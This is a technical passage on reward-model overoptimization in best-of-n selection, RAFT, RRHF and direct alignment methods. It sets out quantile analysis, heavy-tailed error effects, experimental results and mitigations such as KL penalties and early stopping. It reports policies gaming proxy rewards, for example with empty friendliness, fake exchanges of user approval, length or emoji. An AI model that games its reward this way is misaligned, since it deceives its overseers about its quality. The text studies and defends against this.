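The plot's horizontal axis, KL divergence, measures how far a policy has moved, including changes unrelated to the reward. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO moved much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so at equal KL it looks slower both to improve and to overoptimize. They advise against using KL to compare different kinds of optimization. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher gold peak. Comparing each method with its own clean run, as in the test with corrupted scores, avoids most of this problem.

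The gold reward model is also an imperfect measure, because it only models what people prefer. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any mismatch between its labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble each other. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, the gold score keeps rising as the policy learns to write needlessly long ones.

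### Why selection by order can still fail

Let $Q(u)$ be the average gold reward of responses at within-prompt quantile $u$ under the reference policy. The winner of best-of-$n$ has a quantile with density $n u^{n-1}$, so its expected gold reward is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of best-of-$n$ on this standard identity. The proxy's scores enter it only through $u$, so stretching or shifting them changes neither $Q$ nor $V$. $V$ can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that in some part of the ranking, responses with higher scores are worse on average. The decline can last only if that part is near the top.

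The gain from sampling one more response shows which part of the ranking matters at each $n$:

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

An extra response changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner. The factor $u^n$ is the chance that the first $n$ responses all lie below quantile $u$, and $1-u$ is the chance that the new one lies above it. Their product is the chance that the winner jumps over $u$, and each jump adds the change in $Q$ between the old winner and the new one. The product is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for $n = 1$ and 0.98 for $n = 49$. Increasing $n$ therefore shifts the test from the middle of the ranking to only its top.

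As an example, let $Q(u) = u$ up to 0.98 and 0 above it. Gold reward rises steadily with the score, except that the top 2 percent of responses are worthless. The integral is

$$V(n) = \int_0^{0.98} n u^n\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}\, 0.98^{\,n+1}.$$

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 8% | 0.72 |
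| 7 | 1.09 | 13% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 48% | 0.50 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 73% | 0.26 |

The gold reward peaks near $n = 7$. At $n = 32$, it is barely higher than for a single random response, and at $n = 64$ it is much lower.

If every response's gold reward is exactly $Q(u)$, this reward model orders 96 percent of pairs correctly. The other 4 percent are the pairs with one response from the top 2 percent and one from below. The model would score very well on a benchmark that reports average accuracy, and a developer who tested best-of-$n$ only up to $n = 4$ would see a curve that was still rising. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that, in general, changing $Q$ in the top share $\delta$ of responses has little effect on $V$ until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$, so no test up to a given $n$ can rule out a decline beyond it.

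### Which errors spoil the top of the ranking

The shape of $Q$ near the top depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. If a response scores 10, its error is 9 if it is good and 10 if it is bad.

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is overwhelming evidence that the response is good. Under a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose tails shrink by a constant factor per unit, the ratio is 2.7 at this score and at every higher one. Under Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces occasional huge errors, the ratio is only 1.5 at this score and 1.08 at a score of 50. A score that extreme mostly indicates a large error and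 is almost no evidence about the response.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove how the distribution of errors affects best-of-$n$ when true rewards are bounded. With normal errors, $V$ rises toward the best possible reward as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere above the average. With heavier tails, it returns to the average of a random response, erasing any gain from selection. If bad responses get the noisiest scores, they fill the top of the ranking even when the errors are normal, and best-of-$n$ ends up worse than random selection.

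Using only the order gives no protection here, because a huge error still lifts a response to first place.

The researchers tested these predictions with simulated scores. They drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses for each type of error and varied the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 in six steps.

| Errors | Prediction for very large $n$ | Result up to $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
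| Normal | best possible reward | rose at all six correlations |
| Laplace | plateau above the average | no clear downturn |
| Student's $t$, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | average of a random response | peaked and fell at all six |
| Student's $t$, 10 degrees of freedom | average of a random response | borderline |
| Student's $t$, 30 degrees of freedom | average of a random response | still rising |
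| Normal, larger for worse responses | worst possible reward | peaked and fell at four of six |

A better proxy delayed and reduced the downturn but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from $n = 12$ to $n = 32$ and reduced the loss between the peak and $n = 512$ from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward. In theory, the true reward eventually returns to its average with 30 degrees of freedom, but too slowly for any decline to appear by $n = 512$.

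The largest fall in the last row of the table was 1.94 standard deviations. The best possible reward was only 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so selection had become worse than choosing at random. Four of the proxies in that row failed, including one that ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

### Tests on real responses

Real reward models need not follow any of these distributions, so Gui, Shao and colleagues examined PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses to each prompt from four 2024 language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts cover mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge, instruction following, and short Python problems (MBPP+), and each response is labeled correct or incorrect. Thirteen reward models scored the responses. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the researchers compared the accuracy of the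 four highest-scoring responses to each prompt with the accuracy of all 32.

The top four were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all of them on the Python problems.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best $n$ | Accuracy lost by $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
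| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a rise and fall clear enough to rule out chance. For the four models whose best $n$ was 1, any selection made the results worse.

In the example with a worthless top 2 percent, the reward model was excellent except at the very top. All six of these models ranked programs about as well as a coin toss, or worse, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught their failures. The researchers also tested which measure best predicted where a smaller $n$ would help on held-out prompts. The accuracy of the top four did about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy. The spread of the highest scores, which depends on their magnitudes, did worse than guessing.

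The wrong programs ranked near the top looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13 percent longer, more often valid Python, and more often accompanied by an explanation outside the code, but they less often contained examples or checks. Whether the ranking failed also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. A reward model that is safe with one policy may therefore be unsafe with another, including the same policy after further training.

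Overoptimization was mostly, but not entirely, confined to code. A smaller $n$ clearly helped in nine of 130 held-out tests, one of them on the science questions. Looking at only the top two responses instead of the top four also adds a science combination to the failures. A pool of 32 responses is too small to test what happens at $n = 100$.

For larger samples, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers, first with the question and then without it. Only the Tulu-3 8B reward model showed a clear downturn up to $n = 256$, and only when it scored answers without the question. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at $n = 4$ and had fallen 6.0 points by $n = 256$ (95 percent interval, 3.2 to 8.8).

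A control experiment suggests that the reward model failed because the format had changed, rather than because the question was missing. Removing the question had put the answer where a user's message normally goes. When the researchers kept the normal format and replaced the question with a note saying it was omitted, the loss shrank to 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy of top 1% minus average | Best $n$ tested | Points lost by $n = 256$ |
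|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Note in place of the question | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Another problem's question | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

The results in the table closely match the quantile identity. Only one row shows a clear downturn, and it is also the only row where the top 1 percent of answers are worse than average. Those answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final result, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the failure. A small change in how a reward model receives its input can be enough to make the top of its ranking unreliable.

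### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues used proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and mostly a policy with 1.2 billion. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO. By these formulas, best-of-$n$ has lost its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and PPO has at about 7.4 ($e^2$) times. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, a KL divergence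 of about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More comparison data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than guessing. Training four times on the same data did not improve gold reward, whereas using four times as much data improved it greatly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it began with better responses, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

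The shape of these curves is also evidence about the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, though by less. The measured curves did turn down, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind. They attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

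In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold reward model 7 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time. Optimizing against a single reward model led to overoptimization with both PPO and best-of-$n$, which they ran with up to 12,500 responses, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With flipped labels, best-of-$n$ led to overoptimization even when they ranked responses by the average score of five reward models.

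With random flips, the better response still wins more often in every pair, so a proxy could learn the correct order from unlimited data. The extra harm is therefore misordering caused by learning from a limited number of noisy labels.

### Training on ranked responses

Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy unchanged, so its curves do not show what happens when a policy learns from ranked responses. Dong and colleagues ran an initial test of this with RAFT and PPO. They trained two weaker reward models as proxies, one based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and one on GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and used their usual 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. RAFT kept the best of 16 responses.

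Both methods overoptimized against both proxies. The gold reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising or levelled off. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT peaked much higher than PPO in both proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward then dropped steeply. With the GPT-Neo proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline was much smaller.

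This is the most direct published comparison of an order-only method and a magnitude-based one on a gold measure, and it favours RAFT only if training stops near the peak. Like the earlier comparisons of RAFT and PPO, it does not separate the effects of ignoring magnitudes and sampling more responses. The peaks also do not show which method gained more gold reward per nat. All three reward models were trained on the same dataset, so any mistake they share would not show up in the gold curve, and the true decline may have been larger.

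RRHF shows that the source of the responses matters a lot. Yuan and colleagues normally collected responses once, before training. They also tried repeating the cycle of sampling and training, and an online version that updated the sampling policy every 32 optimization steps. All the runs in the table started from Alpaca. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the trained policy's text is under a separate model, GPT-2 medium.

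| When the policy samples | Average best score in the lists | Reward after training | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | −0.95 | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| Again, for a second round | −0.77 | −0.96 | 14.31 |
| Again, for a third round | −0.65 | −0.94 | 14.51 |
| Every 32 steps | – | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| Every 32 steps, with a KL term | – | −0.86 | 19.76 |

The online run without a KL term earned by far the highest reward and produced by far the strangest text. The researchers read its responses and found friendly but meaningless ones that thanked the user, expressed delight and offered further help. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to the scores lowered the perplexity to 19.76 and the reward to −0.86, which is still higher than PPO's −1.03.

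None of these runs had a gold measure. The table reports the proxy reward, and the evidence of overoptimization is the perplexity and the researchers' own reading. That evidence is convincing enough for the run at 0.34, but it leaves open whether the extra reward in the run at −0.86 reflects better answers or milder exploitation of the reward model.

The repeated rounds also show a sign of overoptimization, though a milder one. The gap between the average best score and the trained policy's reward grows from 0.07 in the first round to 0.29 in the third. Yuan and colleagues report that policies trained on fresh samples often learned to add an imaginary exchange to their answers, in which the assistant asks whether its response was helpful and the user says yes. They cut off these exchanges when testing the policy but not when scoring the training responses. When they left the exchanges in,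 the policy's reward stayed close to the best scores, so much of the gap is probably reward that the training responses earned for these exchanges. The policy still improved in other respects. In 100 comparisons with the first-round model, human judges preferred the second-round model 10 times and called the other 90 ties.

A fixed dataset does not prevent overoptimization either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that measures likelihood relative to the reference policy. They tried three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of $\beta$, which controls how far the policy may drift. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

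Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Models with a loose constraint usually did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once, and the largest model was the most resistant. Similar trends appeared with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and on the Helpful and Harmless dataset.

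IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC, and hardly at all with the largest model. The difference may come from how each loss treats a pair it has already learned. IPO narrows the gap between the two responses when it exceeds a target, whereas DPO and SLiC never narrow it. The size of the scores cannot explain the difference, because the training used no scores.

Within a model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly predicted its win rate. As the preferred responses became less likely, the win rate first rose and later fell, so a drop in their likelihood does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not stop the win rate from declining.

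Rafailov and colleagues found that the PPO formula fitted their win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The data show that win rates rise and then fall, but not that these losses overoptimize in the same way as PPO. The researchers suspect a different cause, which is that a loss on pairs does not determine the likelihood of responses outside the data.

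### Selecting at inference and training on the selected responses

Fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ responses can go much further wrong than best-of-$n$ at inference, even though both apply the same reward model to the same kind of list. Selection at inference returns only responses that the reference policy wrote. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the number of samples therefore limits its KL divergence from that policy, however bad the reward model is. Training has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

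Selection can still be unsafe when the ceiling is low. Wahi notes that a small change to a policy can do a lot of harm if the flaw is close to where the policy started. In the example where the top 2 percent is worthless, 3.2 nats halved the gold reward.

The same example shows how training compounds selection, since each perfect round of imitating best-of-8 multiplies the equivalent $n$ by 8.

| Rounds of perfect imitation, $n = 8$ | Equivalent $n$ | KL (nats) | Expected gold reward |
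|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 512 | 5.24 | 0.00 |

A developer who tried best-of-8 at inference would see nearly the best result this reward model can give, and could reasonably decide to train on the selected responses. The second round of training would then leave the model worse than it was before training. Real fine-tuning would take more rounds to do this because it imitates its targets imperfectly, but RAFT runs for 10 rounds or more.

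Rank-based policy gradients approach the same outcome in smaller steps. GOPO's expected advantage is $4u - 2$, so it always reinforces the highest-scoring responses most. For a simplified policy that can adjust each response separately, the gold reward at first rises in proportion to $\int_0^1 (4u-2)\,Q(u)\,du$. This integral is 0.29 in the example, compared with 0.33 if the top 2 percent were as good as their scores imply. The flaw therefore reduces early progress by only 12 percent, which would be easy to miss. It matters more as the policy produces these top-scoring responses more often.

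Training also searches through more responses than best-of-n sampling does for a single prompt at inference. Suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model so well that it always ranks first. Best-of-32 would return it for about one prompt in 30,000. A RAFT round that generates 65,536 responses has about a 6 percent chance of containing the exploit, and ten rounds have nearly an even chance. The policy then learns to imitate the exploit, whereas at inference it would spoil only one answer. If the exploit works on many prompts, as empty friendliness does, the policy can start using it on prompts where it had never been sampled.

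The rarity of failures on real response pools is therefore less reassuring for training than for selection. Those tests covered at most 32 responses per prompt on PPE and 256 on mathematics, all from unchanged policies. With $n = 16$, two perfect rounds of RAFT would be equivalent to selecting the best of 256 responses from the original policy, and three rounds to selecting the best of 4,096. After the third round, the policy would mostly produce responses from a part of the ranking that the tests hardly sampled.

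## Choosing how hard to select, how many rounds to run and when to stop

A developer who trains on ranked responses controls the amount of optimization mainly through the number of responses per prompt and the number of rounds. Their effects compound, because each round selects among responses from a policy that earlier rounds have already shifted toward high scores.

### How rounds compound

The chance that a response falls below the starting policy's quantile $u$ is $u$ before training and $u^n$ after a perfect round of best-of-$n$. Each further round raises it to the power $n$ again, so $k$ perfect rounds equal one round of best-of-$n^k$, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of

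$$k\ln n - 1 + n^{-k}.$$

Three rounds of best-of-8 amount to best-of-512, or 5.24 nats. The first round adds 1.20 nats and each later one about 2. The three rounds generate only 24 responses per prompt, whereas direct selection would need 512. Training therefore makes very strict selection possible with little compute, so the amount of compute used doesn't show whether a run has gone too far.

Sessa and colleagues argue against aiming for best-of-512 in one step because sampling from that target takes 512 responses per prompt and small errors in the estimated quantiles cause very large errors in the weights. The target weights a response at quantile $u$ by $u^{n-1}$, so mistaking a quantile of 0.90 for 0.95 inflates the weight by a factor of 1.5 when $n = 8$ and by about a trillion when $n = 512$. They fix $n$ at 2 and repeat, which also provides more places to stop, at the equivalent of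 best-of-2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the earlier example with a worthless top 2 percent, three perfect rounds of best-of-2 end close to the peak at $n = 7$, while a single perfect round of best-of-32 goes well past it.

### Why real rounds achieve less

RAFT's results fall far short of perfect compounding. More than ten rounds gained less proxy reward than one perfect round, which would match the starting model's best-of-$n$ score. With $n = 8$ and a sampling temperature of 1.0, Dong and colleagues needed 15 to 18 rounds to converge, and the final model scored 2.143, against 2.48 for the starting model's best of eight. With $n = 32$ the gap was wider, at 2.294 against 3.43.

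In the run that sampled at 0.7, the temperature used for testing, the starting model averaged 0.772 and its best of eight averaged 3.41. The trained model scored 2.198. If the starting model's scores follow a bell curve, a rough estimate puts that between what it would have scored with best-of-2 and best-of-3.

One reason is that each round trains the policy on only 2,048 winners, and part of what makes a response win is specific to its prompt and does not carry over to new ones. The policy's responses also become more alike, so the best of eight beats the average by less. This shortfall should not reassure a developer much, because a simple habit that the reward model overrates, such as adding emoji, probably carries over to new prompts more easily than real quality does.

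RRHF's gains shrank with each repeated round. The first round raised Alpaca's reward by 0.16, the second by 0.06 and the third by 0.02, to −0.94. Yuan and colleagues measured −0.97 for plain best-of-4 sampling from the starting model, so three rounds of training scored only 0.03 higher. With perfect compounding, three rounds of four samples would have matched best-of-64 sampling, which would score about −0.70 if the scores follow a bell curve.

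The training lists show where some of the reward went. Each list contained four of the policy's own samples and the dataset's two responses. The dataset's responses average −1.50, so subtracting their contribution gives the average for the policy's samples. Unlike the test scores, these averages include any text after the first turn of dialogue.

| Policy | Own training samples, whole | Test responses, cut off | Difference |
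|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.20 | −1.18 | −0.02 |
| After one round | −0.95 | −1.02 | 0.07 |
| After two rounds | −0.83 | −0.96 | 0.13 |

Before training, the text after the first turn added nothing to the score. After two rounds it added about 0.13, probably because of the imaginary exchanges with satisfied users. Over those two rounds, the average score of whole samples rose by 0.37, but the score of the part a user would read rose by only 0.22. These figures are approximate because the prompts and sampling methods differed between the two columns.

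### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when a model trains again and again on selected samples of its own output. They had image generators in mind, where users pick a favourite from several pictures and the favourites end up in the next training set. In their model, the curator sees $K$ samples and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so a slightly worse sample still wins often. If each new model fits the picks exactly, then

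$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The guaranteed progress in each round is proportional to the variance that remains. The variance eventually vanishes, and the model converges to its initial distribution restricted to the responses with the highest reward. Selection can therefore only find what the starting policy could already produce, and it removes everything else. If no two responses tie, each prompt ends up with a single answer.

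How fast variety disappears depends on whether selection uses the size of the rewards or only their order. With very large $K$, one round of this soft selection multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales the total to 1. After $t$ rounds, the model matches the optimum of ordinary RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. The selection pressure therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas in best-of-$n$ it grows as $n^t$.

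Suppose the policy gives only responses A to D, each with equal probability. After one round of soft selection, it gives A 53 percent of the time and B 43 percent, and after ten rounds it still gives B 12 percent of the time. One round of best-of-8 cuts B to 10 percent, and a second cuts it to about one in a hundred million. An order-only method thus quickly loses good alternatives because it ignores when responses, such as A and B, score almost the same.

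Diversity can be lost even when curators disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) considers curators who differ, and the model again converges to the part of the initial distribution that maximizes a reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting rewards from round to round, so that what survives doesn't depend on a single reward.

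A simpler protection is to mix responses from the reference policy into every round's training data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ still rises above the reference policy's. Let $w$ be the share of the data that consists of best-of-$n$ winners, and let $F_t(u)$ be the probability that the policy's response falls below quantile $u$ after $t$ rounds. With perfect fitting,

$$F_{t+1}(u) = (1-w)\,u + w\,F_t(u)^n.$$

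With $w = 1/2$, no response ever loses more than half of its original probability. But when $n = 8$, the other half of the policy's output still collapses onto the top of the ranking. In the example with a worthless top 2 percent, the gold reward would settle near 0.24, half of its starting value. The collapse disappears only if $w$ is at most $1/n$, which for $n = 8$ means at most one winner for every seven reference responses. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* likewise describes mixing as a partial remedy.

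### A KL budget from the amount of preference data

How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons, $M$, and the KL budget, $K$. They imagine a large collection of responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of them suitable. Then no policy, however it uses the comparisons, can gain more than

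$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the reference policy. The first limit comes from the budget, since a policy that stays within $K$ nats cannot concentrate enough on good responses to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Nothing is known about the responses that no comparison includes.

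The recommended budget is therefore about $\ln(pM)$. Because $p$ is unknown for real prompts, the formula can only show how the budget should change with more data. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as large an $n$. Another perfect round of best-of-8 needs eight times the data. The gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends instead on $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$. By this more cautious measure, ten times as many comparisons support only 1.15 more nats, and another round needs 64 times the data. A developer who found that the gold reward peaked at 3 nats with 10,000 comparisons could plan for between 4.2 and 5.3 nats with 100,000.

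Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gold reward with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in $\sqrt{M}$. A line in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, though for the larger proxies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. Under either fit, the returns from more data diminish steeply. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40 percent.

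The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The experiments also selected responses without training a policy.

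To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full order. They then draw about $e^K$ suitable responses at random and pick the highest-ranked. This is best-of-$n$, and it uses no score magnitudes. Noisy labels don't change the result much, because with enough responses, ranking them by their share of wins gives nearly the right order. When the KL budget is the tighter limit and both limits are large, this rule gains almost as much as any policy can, including one that uses magnitudes.

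That conclusion holds for errors that average out. In the theoretical model, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate from the data, so the gold reward levels off as the budget grows but never falls. A real reward model also makes systematic errors, which turn the plateau into a decline.

### Reading the selected data and tracking variety

Reading the selected responses and measuring their variety can expose a flaw, such as the emoji and # signs in RAFT's early run, before the policy learns it. Filtering out flawed responses before ranking would work slightly better than deleting them after they win, because the prompt could then still supply its next-best response as an example.

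A developer who tracks only the reward can miss changes in the variety of a model's output. One measure of variety is the share of two-word sequences in the output that are distinct, which was 0.250 for the starting model. After RAFT with $n = 8$, it fell to 0.230 in the run that sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and rose to 0.263 in the run at 1.0, although the two models' rewards differed by only 0.055.

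Word statistics of this kind pool the answers to many prompts, so they can stay high even if the policy gives only one answer to each. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would reveal this. A suitable measure is the average edit distance between pairs of texts, where edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) used this measure to track models trained repeatedly on their own output. Even when newly generated text made up only a quarter of the data in each generation, variety disappeared within 50 generations. Fresh data slowed the loss but did not stop it.

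The spread of scores among responses to the same prompt is also worth plotting, because it determines how much the next round can gain. In RRHF's lists, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.66 to 0.57 and then to 0.56, even though two of the six responses never changed.

### Stopping when the proxy levels off

In the RAFT and PPO runs with weak proxies, the gold reward usually fell while the proxy reward was flat or rising much more slowly than before. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. Their convergence test, which requires three rounds in a row with about the same reward, would stop training too late, because the gold reward may start falling during those rounds. Saving the model after every round lets a developer go back to the last one before the plateau.

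Stopping when the average quantile starts to rise more slowly may still be one round too late. In the example with a worthless top 2 percent, the average quantile of the policy's responses rises from 0.50 to 0.89 in the first perfect round of best-of-8 and to 0.98 in the second. The slowdown is visible only after the second round, in which the gold reward falls from 0.74 to 0.26.

The rule also fails when the proxy reward never levels off. In RRHF's online run, the model reached its highest reward by producing friendly nonsense, and a developer watching only the reward curve would have seen no reason to stop. Only an independent measure, such as human comparisons of each round's model with the starting model, works in both cases.

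### Penalizing drift in the ranking

Dong and colleagues also tried to limit drift directly. Before ranking, they subtracted a penalty from each score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

All the runs used $n = 8$ and a temperature of 1.0.

| $\beta$ | Reward | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 0.263 |
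| 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 | 0.264 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 | 0.257 |
| 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 | 0.260 |

A larger penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model but lowered its reward, by 0.114 at $\beta = 0.1$. Nearly all of that drop was already present at $\beta = 0.01$. Perplexity and variety hardly changed, whereas in PPO a stronger penalty improved perplexity. Because the test has no gold measure, it does not show whether the lost reward was real quality or the start of overoptimization. The penalty also requires running the reference policy on every response.

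Subtracting the penalty makes the method sensitive to the scale of the rewards again, so a new reward model needs a new $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a drift of just over 2 nats is enough to reverse the order of A and B, but reversing C and D would take 74 nats. The penalty therefore determines the order on prompts where scores are close together and has almost no effect where they are far apart. Among responses with nearly equal scores, it favours those that training has reinforced least, which should slow the loss of variety.

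A developer can keep the penalty without depending on the reward model's scale by ranking responses on $\ln u - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $u$ is the response's estimated quantile under the reference policy, as in BOND. The value of $\beta$ then means the same for every reward model, and Sessa and colleagues' formula $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ relates it to best-of-$n$ sampling. Another option is to measure the KL divergence after each round and stop at a fixed budget, which doesn't change the ranking.

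### Capping n and selecting more softly

A developer with a gold measure for even a few hundred prompts can choose $n$ from data. Gui, Shao and colleagues split the prompts of each task in half. If the top-ranked responses in one half were worse than average, they took the best $n$ from that half as a cap and tested it on the other. Compared with always selecting from 32 responses, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations of task and reward model. On the six combinations whose top four responses were worse than average, the gain was about 9 points. The test is valid only up to the number of responses it covers, and in training that limit applies to the compounded $n^k$. Repeating the test on samples from the current policy restarts the compounding and also catches flaws that matter only for the new policy.

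Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, find the best setting by calculation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts proxy scores to quantiles and solves for the point where the expected gold reward stops rising. For best-of-$n$, with $Q(u)$ as the average gold reward at quantile $u$, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

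In the example where the top 2 percent of responses are worthless, the solution is 6.6, which rounds to the peak at 7. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded gold reward, but this requires a further assumption about $Q$. If the top 0.001 percent of responses in the example were excellent instead of worthless, the curve would rise, fall, and rise again at very large $n$. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the correct result, that the curve turns no more often than $Q$ does.

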